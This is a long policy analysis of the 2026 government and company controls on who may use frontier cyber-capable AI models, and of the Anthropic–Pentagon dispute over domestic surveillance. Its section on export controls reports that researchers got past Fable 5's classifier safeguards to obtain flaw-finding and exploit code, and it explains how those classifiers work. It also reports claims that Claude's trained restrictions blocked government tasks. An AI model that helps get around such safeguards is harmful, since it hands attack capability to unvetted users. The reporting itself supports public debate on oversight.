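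AI also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. Murphy and Stone therefore argue that these organisations will have to repair flaws faster than today's best defenders do, or run software that can withstand more attacks.

A model that finds more flaws does little for an organisation that can't fix them. Suppose a hospital's technician can fix ten flaws a month. A scan that finds 120 creates a year's work, and a stronger model that finds 240 creates two years' work. The hospital would benefit more from a second technician, or from a model that picked out the five flaws an attacker could exploit. Some of the flaws will be in medical equipment that only the manufacturer can patch.

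A *Lawfare* article argues that access alone does not create defensive capacity, and OpenAI also says that access is useful only with training and support. In September the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help, which it wanted defenders to use within about six months. The intended recipients included utilities, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares security information among US state and local bodies, combines access with hands-on help for public agencies and water systems.

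This is a serious attempt to reach organisations that a partner list tends to miss. But the subsidy is largely AI usage, which is easiest to use for organisations that already know what to do with it, and six months is a short time to train people or replace old equipment. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free usage, along with technical help. It says teams used this support to develop patches and confirm fixes without interrupting the water supply. It does not say how many flaws were fixed, which would be a better measure of what the $1 billion achieves than the amount of AI used.

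Trailing-edge organisations may gain more when someone else uses the model to fix software they rely on, as Mozilla did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome, which Google fixed. Johnson reports that OpenAI has also used its GPT-6 models to find at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, all of which have since been patched.

### Five applicants

OpenAI makes the final decision on every application, but its published rules settle a good deal in advance.

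| Applicant | Blue | Red | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Passes | Probably passes | Easy to verify, with staff who run authorised test attacks |
| Rural hospital | Passes | Probably fails | Nobody there does advanced security research |
| Unpaid open-source maintainer | Passes as an individual | Cannot apply | Red is for organisations |
| Anonymous security researcher | Fails | Cannot apply | Will not show ID |
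| Exiled journalist's support group | Uncertain | Probably fails | Registration, location, and a ban on serving outsiders |

**The bank** has a legal identity that Persona can confirm and a department that can meet the security requirements. It probably also has a "red team" of employees who attack the bank's systems to find weaknesses, which is the kind of work Red is for. The bank would need another approval for GPT-6 Cyber. It can't build Daybreak into a product for its customers, but it loses little from this restriction.

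**The hospital** can probably get Blue, but somebody then has to set up the access, run the scans and read the results. A security company in OpenAI's partner programme could do this instead. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, access to the model stays with the partner, so the hospital would receive the findings without running anything itself. For a hospital with one technician, that is probably better than having its own access, provided it can afford the partner's bill.

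**The maintainer** can get Blue by paying for a plan, buying a key and showing ID, but a 17-year-old maintainer can't. Individuals can't get Red, so a bank that runs the maintainer's program can examine its copy using GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals, while the person who has to fix the program gets the public version of the model. Other schemes partly make up for this. OpenAI gives selected maintainers access to its code-scanning tool, and more than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, joined an initiative to help them fix flaws, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

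An anonymous researcher fails the identity check only if they want to be anonymous to OpenAI. Nothing in the rules stops a person from showing Persona a passport and publishing under a pseudonym. That is enough for someone hiding from online harassment, but it doesn't help someone who fears that a government could obtain the records.

**The support group** is the hardest case. Such a group might be a small nonprofit, run by exiles, that examines journalists' phones for spyware. Analysing malicious programs is one of Blue's main purposes, each phone's owner can give explicit permission, and nonprofits are on OpenAI's list for subsidised access. But the group may not be registered as a legal entity in its new country, and its members may hold expired passports that only the government they fled can renew. Some may live where Daybreak is unavailable. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI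 is also tightening its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

Even a registered group with valid passports might not qualify, because OpenAI limits Daybreak to an organisation's internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services". Checking other people's phones looks very much like such a service. The group would probably have to join the partner programme, alongside companies such as Cisco.

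### Whether identity checks are worth their cost

The checks do some good. A criminal whom OpenAI bans can open another ordinary account in minutes, but needs another identity to return to Blue. Physical keys protect honest users' accounts, which others could otherwise easily steal to get around the vetting. Even so, OpenAI does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse, and a passport proves only who somebody is. A spy agency can supply an employee with genuine papers and a plausible employer, which a frightened volunteer usually can't provide.

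The case for checks is much stronger for Red than for Blue. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, GPT-5.6-Cyber helped with a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies, which a thief could use to take over someone's accounts. OpenAI can reasonably demand a name before giving anyone that kind of help. Explaining what a suspicious program on a journalist's phone does is far less dangerous, yet it falls under the same identity check as writing attack code. If OpenAI could reliably tell the two kinds of request apart, it could let unidentified people analyse spyware while keeping the check for attacks.

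People with reason to fear a state take a further risk by applying. Their application links their legal name to an interest in security research, and monitoring can add a record of their work. A court in the country where the company operates may order it to hand over these records. OpenAI may not want to help a government find a dissident, but it could still lose the records or have to surrender them unless it avoids collecting them.

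Police have none of these difficulties. They have official identities, and law enforcement organisations are already among Daybreak's approved users. OpenAI forbids all users, including police, to break into systems "without proper authorization", but a government can often authorise itself. Italian intelligence had legal approval to put spyware on the phones of two sea rescuers. If OpenAI accepted such approval as proper authorisation, the agency that infected the phones would get access more easily than the volunteers who examine such phones.

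OpenAI could reduce this imbalance and keep its identity checks by approving an established group such as Citizen Lab as a partner. The group's staff would show their passports to OpenAI, then examine phones for people, such as exiles, who cannot safely identify themselves. That would work only if OpenAI were willing to approve groups that governments, including some of its customers, would prefer it to reject.

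## The US government decides who the trusted partners are

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited AI companies to choose those users together with the US government. Ten days later, export controls forced Anthropic to shut off two models it had just released, and by mid-July the White House was reportedly choosing who could use new ones. Congress had passed no law on any of this, and outsiders did not know the criteria for choosing users.

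### What the executive order provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the NSA director sets after consulting other officials. The tests are classified, but officials may share the results with developers.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select them. All of this is voluntary. The order's wording allows the government to have the model more than 30 days before the public does, because the partners also get it before the public. News reports tend to describe the 30 days as a head start on the public rather than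 on the partners.

| Stage | Who has the model | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government | 30 days |
| 2 | The government and its trusted partners | None |
| 3 | Everyone | |

Selected partners had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 12 days before the government cleared it for everyone. If the government had also used its full 30 days, it would have had the model 42 days before the public. That is a lead of about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 7 for a six-month lead. Such a lead hardly matters for general work, but six weeks with a better model could matter a great deal for breaking into a phone or a foreign ministry.

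The NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone, which is a good reason to let its director set the threshold. But the agency also breaks into foreign networks, and a lower threshold lets the government see more models first. The order calls for limits on how officials use a model during their 30 days, but leaves the details to a later framework. If an agency finds a software flaw in that time and wants to keep it secret, the existing review process for such flaws presumably applies.

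Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities would rarely be chosen as trusted partners. The order also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to make security tools easier for these organisations to get. The tools can include covered models "where appropriate". However, the order provides no funding of its own, and the administration had proposed cutting CISA's budget.

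The Treasury Department had 30 days to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. If three companies scan the same open-source program and each finds the same 40 flaws, the volunteers who maintain it could receive 120 reports. A working clearinghouse would send them 40, with the most dangerous first.

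The clearinghouse could help outsiders more than early access does, since it deals with the backlog of repairs that Project Glasswing ran into. It also creates a list of unpatched flaws that would be useful to any intelligence agency. The order gives the NSA an advisory role in setting up the clearinghouse and doesn't prohibit using the list for attacks.

The order's section on frontier models can't be used to create a mandatory licence for AI models. The order also includes a standard disclaimer that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a company that officials turn down as a trusted partner can't sue them for breaking the order.

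### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from both. His letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026).

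US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The ban therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

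The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the restricted version.

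Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports much less. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic's explanation depends on how the safeguards work. Small AI systems called classifiers watch each conversation and block risky requests. Anthropic had set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who gets past them may only unlock something blocked as a precaution. A "universal" bypass would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, but Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable.

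The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have unlocked more than those examples. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. The government's case is even harder to assess. When Anthropic shut the models off, it said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

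On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department did not say how many partners there were or how it had picked them, according to GovCon Wire. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back five days earlier because the government trusted the people using it.

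Anthropic added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models, technical staff to help test them, computing power for government research, and its reports on attackers before publication. Some of these commitments built on earlier cooperation. The controls lasted less than three weeks, but the promises let the government examine every important model that follows more closely.

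### Who received GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day that Mythos 5 returned. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. CEO Sam Altman called this "bad news", and OpenAI said that this kind of vetting should not become the long-term default.

Quartz (2026) describes the partners as government-approved. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which does not show whether officials chose the partners, vetoed some of them or only received the list.

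On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner treats this as the moment when government approval became an established step in releasing a frontier model. Conner is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank.

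Nine days later, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could have the latest models. A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve private companies' AI releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because choosing who gets a model early is different from approving its release. The denial is harder to reconcile with the green light for GPT-5.6. The clearinghouse launched that same week, about two weeks after the deadline in the executive order.

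### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models by the August 1 deadline. On August 4, White House staff went through it with selected companies. The White House did not plan to show it to anyone else. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details.

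Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, but not open-weight ones, that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials from various parts of the administration conduct the review, so no single office is responsible for it. Companies are supposed to submit models that are almost ready for release.

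That definition seems broader than the one in the executive order, which depends on a test of hacking ability. A company might have a model well below the NSA's hacking threshold and still not know whether officials consider the model a national security risk for some other reason.

The developer's employees would also have limited access to their own model during the review, which could last 30 days. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that governance proposals have often overlooked how companies use unreleased models internally. A company that can't use its newest model for a month gets less help from it in building the next one, so the framework could slightly reduce a leading developer's advantage. It could also increase the government's, because officials might be the only people making full use of the country's best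 model during the review.

By September, trusted partner status was "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. Companies wanted to join even though they couldn't read the programme's rules. Foreign governments did not know whether they could qualify, and the White House wanted to review new American models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

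The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and who may see it. No report of its publication has appeared since.

### The releases from September to November

After the framework was finished, companies' descriptions of their launches read much as they had before the government became involved.

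| Model | Date in 2026 | Who got it, by public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 26 (restored) | Partners approved by the Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | A small group at the government's request, then everyone after clearance |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Anthropic's vetted partners, while the public got Fable 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, then other customers |
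| Mythos 5.2 | November | Organisations in Anthropic's verification programmes, while the public got Fable 5.2 |

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the public launch of Fable 5.1 without a partner-only stage. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had one, but that OpenAI expected it to last only days. Astra was an especially strong candidate for government review because it was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking, meaning that it might break into well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

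In November Anthropic told security teams, in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to apply through its Cyber Verification Program. The page mentions no government clearance for the model. The government still had some influence, because since October it had been helping Anthropic vet applicants for the programme's top tier. OpenAI likewise used its own Daybreak tiers for the GPT-6.2 models it released that month.

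The government may have stepped back after July, once it was satisfied with the companies' safeguards and lists. Or the reviews may have continued under agreements that stop companies from discussing them, since the executive order provides for nondisclosure requirements. The two possibilities differ greatly in who controls access, and outsiders can't tell which is true.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

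The Center for American Progress argues that the government now has what amounts to a licensing system. The government sets the standard a model must meet, has a say in who gets the model early, and influences when everyone else can have it. The framework is voluntary, but any company considering refusal knows what happened to Anthropic. The center considers the export controls an implicit threat to every future model.

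Critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

The Center for American Progress also considers the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to create a mandatory licence. They do contradict the spirit of the promise, but its wording only prevents officials from using that section of the order to require a licence. The Commerce Department relied on its separate powers over exports, which existed before the order and would remain if the president withdrew it, so a stronger promise in the order would not have protected Anthropic.

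It is less clear that OpenAI gave in because of a threat. It was already discussing its models with the government and might have accepted a short delay without Anthropic's example. But the center's interpretation is plausible, because OpenAI announced the limited launch two weeks after the government imposed the controls on its main competitor, and it openly regretted the limits.

An actual licensing system would probably treat companies better in some respects. Licensing laws usually set out what an applicant must prove, give officials a deadline and allow an appeal against a refusal. As far as the public record shows, a company that cooperates with the voluntary framework has none of these protections, even though the government has shown it can take a model off the market within three days of its launch.

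### How secret rules could entrench large firms

Developers who have read the framework can design their security and testing around the review and warn customers about a likely delay. Semafor notes that companies the White House did not brief could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Nolan reports that smaller developers also worry customers will start to prefer models that look "government-approved". If they do, the extra sales would help the largest developers pay for their next models.

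In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Two Washington technology policy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the effort. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the coalition thinks secrecy benefits the biggest AI companies.

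This argument is only partly convincing when applied to developers. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, so they can release a model without waiting 30 days or locking out their own staff. Reviews are a burden as well as a privilege, and the leading companies bear most of that burden. The worry is stronger for a small company whose model is approaching the frontier, because it can't tell when the rules will start to apply.

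Secret rules probably do more harm to companies that want early access than to those that build models. A new security firm competing with CrowdStrike needs to know how to qualify as a trusted partner. If officials choose CrowdStrike because they already know it, the newcomer will get each new model later, and its customers may reasonably choose the firm with the better tools. A delay of 12 days would do little damage by itself, but the executive order sets no maximum, and the delay could recur with every release.

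Google, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the August briefing and were among Anthropic's first Glasswing partners. They therefore have a better idea than most companies of how the government will treat their own models, and they have already had early access to Anthropic's.

### A hypothetical about two political parties

The Center for American Progress illustrates what secret selection could allow with a hypothetical case in which the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and turns down the Democratic National Committee. Only one party would have the newest AI during the campaign, and the public might never find out. There is no evidence that this has happened.

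Hackers target political parties. Russian intelligence broke into the Democratic National Committee's computers before the 2016 election, and either party's national committee could make an honest case that it needs better defences. But a model that protects a party's email can also help it write advertisements and study voters. An official who wanted to favour one party could approve its application for access on genuine security grounds and delay the other's.

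The benefit might be small if the public got a similar model a few days later, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. It would be larger if the restricted version could also search the other party's systems for flaws. Either way, the losing party would have trouble proving unfair treatment, because it could not compare the decision with any published criteria.

The developer would probably know who the partners were, and an employee could tell a reporter. That is a check on the government, but an unreliable one, because the company might need the government's goodwill to release the model on time, and a nondisclosure agreement might cover the list.

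The center also imagines a president blocking one company's model and allowing a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president or a relative has invested. It thinks the danger is greater under Trump, citing the administration's treatment of its critics and the Pentagon's separate attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". But its main argument applies to any president, because the next administration would inherit the same discretion, and members of the other party would then have reason to worry.

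### The case for acting quickly

A short emergency restriction was a reasonable precaution given what officials knew on June 12. They had a report that outsiders had got around the safeguards on a publicly available model, but they did not yet have Anthropic's later test results. If the bypass had been universal, criminals and foreign spies could have used it to steal data while the government studied the problem. Nobody could have undone those thefts, whereas Anthropic could restore the model in a day if the restriction proved unnecessary.

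The Center for American Progress accepts much of this. It says that the action may have been legitimate, that another administration might have done something similar, and that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model.

Export controls were a poor fit for the problem. They apply to foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass. They also covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted, so organisations repairing important software lost access to it for two weeks. Some foreign partners waited longer. An order limited to Fable 5 would have stopped the public from using the bypass and let defenders keep Mythos 5.

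There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the government's hacking tests secret. If the government published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign agencies could learn which abilities most worry US officials. But this argument applies only to the tests. The government could still publish the qualifications for a trusted partner, the deadline for a decision and the name of the office that hears complaints.

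Speed also becomes less necessary over time. In June the government had to respond to a new kind of model within days, but by October the framework had been finished for more than two months.

### Proposed remedies

The coalition's request is the simplest, because the White House could publish the framework without waiting for Congress. Companies would learn what officials expect of them, and journalists could compare decisions with the rules. The government could also publish the list of trusted partners. Attackers might then try to steal those partners' accounts, but Anthropic named its main Glasswing partners on the first day. Waiting a few months to publish the list would reduce the risk.

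Publishing the rules does not oblige anyone to follow them. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to hold hearings and pass a law that lets a president restrict a model only temporarily. The law would require disclosure, provide access to the courts and possibly give Congress a way to overturn the decision. Anthropic, the company most affected, also wants a transparent process written into regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers.

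| Remedy | What it might have changed in June 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Companies would have known how to regain Mythos 5 | Officials could still ignore or rewrite them |
| Time limit | A 14-day limit would have forced the government to renew the controls | A president could renew them repeatedly |
| Court review | Anthropic could have made the government show a judge its evidence | Judges often defer to the government on national security |
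| Congressional override | Probably nothing, since the controls ended after 18 days | Congress is slow |

Allowing court review would be the biggest change. The main US export control law exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules that let companies challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the government had violated the Constitution, but that is harder than showing that officials had misread a technical report. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so a review would not have to reveal how the bypass worked.

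Courts would be less help to an organisation that never became a trusted partner, because it would first have to learn that officials had considered and rejected it. A law could require officials to give a written decision within, say, two weeks and allow an appeal to someone outside their office. Without such a law, a right to sue would mostly benefit companies large enough to have contacts in the administration.

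A congressional override needs careful design, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. The president must also sign the measure, or two-thirds of both chambers must vote to override a veto. Few presidents would sign a measure cancelling a restriction they had just imposed. Congress could avoid this problem by making every restriction expire after a fixed period unless Congress votes to extend it. The president would then have to persuade Congress that the danger is real.

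Two bills, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, take up parts of this agenda. The FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told reporters that governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress regards both bills as early attempts to address some of the problems.

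Civilian control would reduce the conflict of interest at the NSA, which gains from early access to the models that its director classifies as dangerous. But it would not guarantee openness. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations without revealing how it chose them.

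## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over domestic surveillance

Governments give their armed forces and intelligence agencies early access to AI because they defend the country, but a model that can sort a foreign army's messages can also sort records about the country's own citizens. In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publicly disagreed over whether the department could use Anthropic's model Claude to sort records about US citizens.

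### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms let the Pentagon use Claude in ways ordinary customers couldn't, including for some intelligence work and offensive hacking. They prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

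In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace these terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

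Anthropic had no way to enforce either ban. The department ran Claude on systems where Anthropic could not read the requests, change the model or switch it off. If officials had used Claude to watch Americans, Anthropic would probably not have known.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential rather than dangerous and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply it without the restrictions.

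Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have prevented military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as running payroll.

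The formal designation that followed was narrower and kept Anthropic out of the department's own technology contracts. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, warned in a memo that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. He approved that warning on March 2, and two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

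### Two courts and two answers

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, 2–1, September 25 |
| Why the court thought the department acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
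| Result | Blocks the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' other business and one designation | Upholds the other designation, so the department can exclude Claude from its contracts |

The difference in wording explains part of the split, because an American company is easier to call "any person" than "an adversary". But the judges also disagreed about the department's motives. In California, Judge Rita Lin relied on Michael's friendly email and on the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Officials' announcements had attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, so Lin thought the government would have punished a quiet refusal less severely.

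The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found ample support for the department's fears. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also argued about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas, which left officials unsure that Claude would work when they needed it.

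The California record makes these incidents look less alarming. Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's role. Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

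In June, the hidden limits in Fable 5 made it more plausible that Claude might contain secret restrictions. The Pentagon tests each Claude model before deploying it, but a test could miss a restriction that affects only rare requests. That risk is a reason to test more or to buy from another company, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a military system.

The third D.C. judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

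Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it. At the start of December, one designation had been struck down and the other was still in force. After the California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

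By April, after the blacklisting, the NSA had begun to use Mythos, Anthropic's best model, according to news reports cited in the California case. The NSA is part of the department that had labelled Anthropic a security risk.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and AI-directed autonomous weapons. It would run its models in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. In principle, these measures would let OpenAI notice misuse that Anthropic could not see.

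Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff. Other critics pointed out that the published surveillance clause mostly referred to existing law. Within days OpenAI announced an amendment under which the department would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use the models.

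The amendment is stricter than "all lawful uses", because it rules out some uses of purchased data that may be legal. But the word "intentionally" means that an agency that collects records about thousands of Americans while searching for foreign agents can argue that it never meant to monitor them. OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders cannot check for exceptions elsewhere.

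The amendment also makes the treatment of Anthropic harder to justify. If the department could accept a surveillance limit from OpenAI, a similar limit from Anthropic was hardly an intolerable danger. Officials could reply that OpenAI had accepted the law as the starting point, whereas Anthropic wanted its own rule to take precedence over the law. But that is a dispute about who makes the final decision, and a department that dislikes a supplier's terms can choose another supplier.

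### Why "lawful" settles so little

A contract that allows "all lawful uses" leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice, the agency's own lawyers decide first, often in secret. From 2006 the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under an interpretation of the Patriot Act that a secret court had approved. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the act had never authorised it. For those nine years, an AI company that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would have had no contractual ground for refusing to help analyse the records.

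People who suspect that an agency is watching them also struggle to get a court to rule on it. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the US Army's surveillance of civilian protesters. The protesters argued that the programme discouraged them from speaking, but the court wanted evidence of a more specific harm. A person who never learns of a secret profile is unlikely to have that evidence.

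Some of the limits are also easy to change. Pentagon rules bar the department's intelligence agencies from collecting information on Americans solely to monitor their political speech. A later administration can loosen such rules without Congress, which would widen the range of "lawful uses" without any change to the contract.

### How a data purchase becomes a list of protesters

Phone apps often send a user's location to advertising companies, and data brokers collect and resell these records. The records usually contain an advertising ID instead of a name. Suppose a federal agency buys a month of location records for one city, along with browsing records that use the same IDs, and wants to know who attended a protest.

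| Step | What US law restricts |
|---|---|
| Get the location records | Demanding them from a phone company generally requires a warrant, but buying them from a broker may not |
| List the phones that were at the protest | Little, once the agency holds the data |
| See where each phone spends the night, and match the address to a name | Little, if the agency uses public records or buys the names |
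| Add each person's browsing history | Intercepting it live requires a court order, but buying it may not |
| Store a profile of each protester | The Privacy Act restricts records of political activity, with an exception for authorised law enforcement |
| Question, investigate or punish people on the list | The First Amendment bars retaliation for protest, if the person can prove that was the reason |

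The main gap is in the first step. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The ruling did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for purchased data. A separate law stops phone companies from simply handing customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover brokers that get their records from apps.

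Most legal limits apply when the agency acquires the data or acts on it. Between those points, the main protection used to be the amount of work involved. If 5,000 phones were at the protest and an analyst needed two hours per profile, the job would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year. No agency would do that for an ordinary march. If an AI system can produce a profile for a dollar, the list costs $5,000 and could be ready the next morning. The agency could then do the same for the next march and search for people who attended both.

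An AI system could do more than produce a list. It could use the browsing records to guess who organised the march, who is in debt and who has been visiting an abortion clinic. It will make mistakes. If it matches 5% of the phones to the wrong person, 250 people will have somebody else's politics recorded in their files. Others will be on the list only because they live on the route. The agency might catch these errors by checking each profile, but it would then lose most of the savings.

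This is the strongest part of Anthropic's argument. Every step could have been legal before AI, and the law did little to stop it because surveilling everyone was too expensive. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in a 2012 case about GPS tracking, writing that the greatest protections of privacy before computers had been practical.

### What agencies are known to have done

Several parts of the example are documented, but the evidence that agencies have put them all together is much thinner.

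The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it had bought phone location data covering Americans and had searched the American records five times in two and a half years. The NSA confirmed in a letter published in 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet connections. Neither admission mentioned AI or protesters. A panel of experts advising the director of national intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that purchased data could identify everyone who attended a rally, but the warning did not describe a known operation.

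Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has gone further with the tools. In 2025 it bought access to Webloc, a program that lets a user draw a shape on a map, list the phones inside it and follow them to where their owners probably live. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems also includes a tool from the data company Palantir that summarises tips from the public for ICE. These records show that ICE has the technology to do much of what the example describes, but not that it has used the technology on a demonstration.

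State Department officials told reporters in March 2025 that they would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support of Hamas, and revoke visas. Three unions sued that October, alleging that the government was using AI to monitor the views of visa holders and permanent residents on a large scale. Their description of how the system works is still an allegation.

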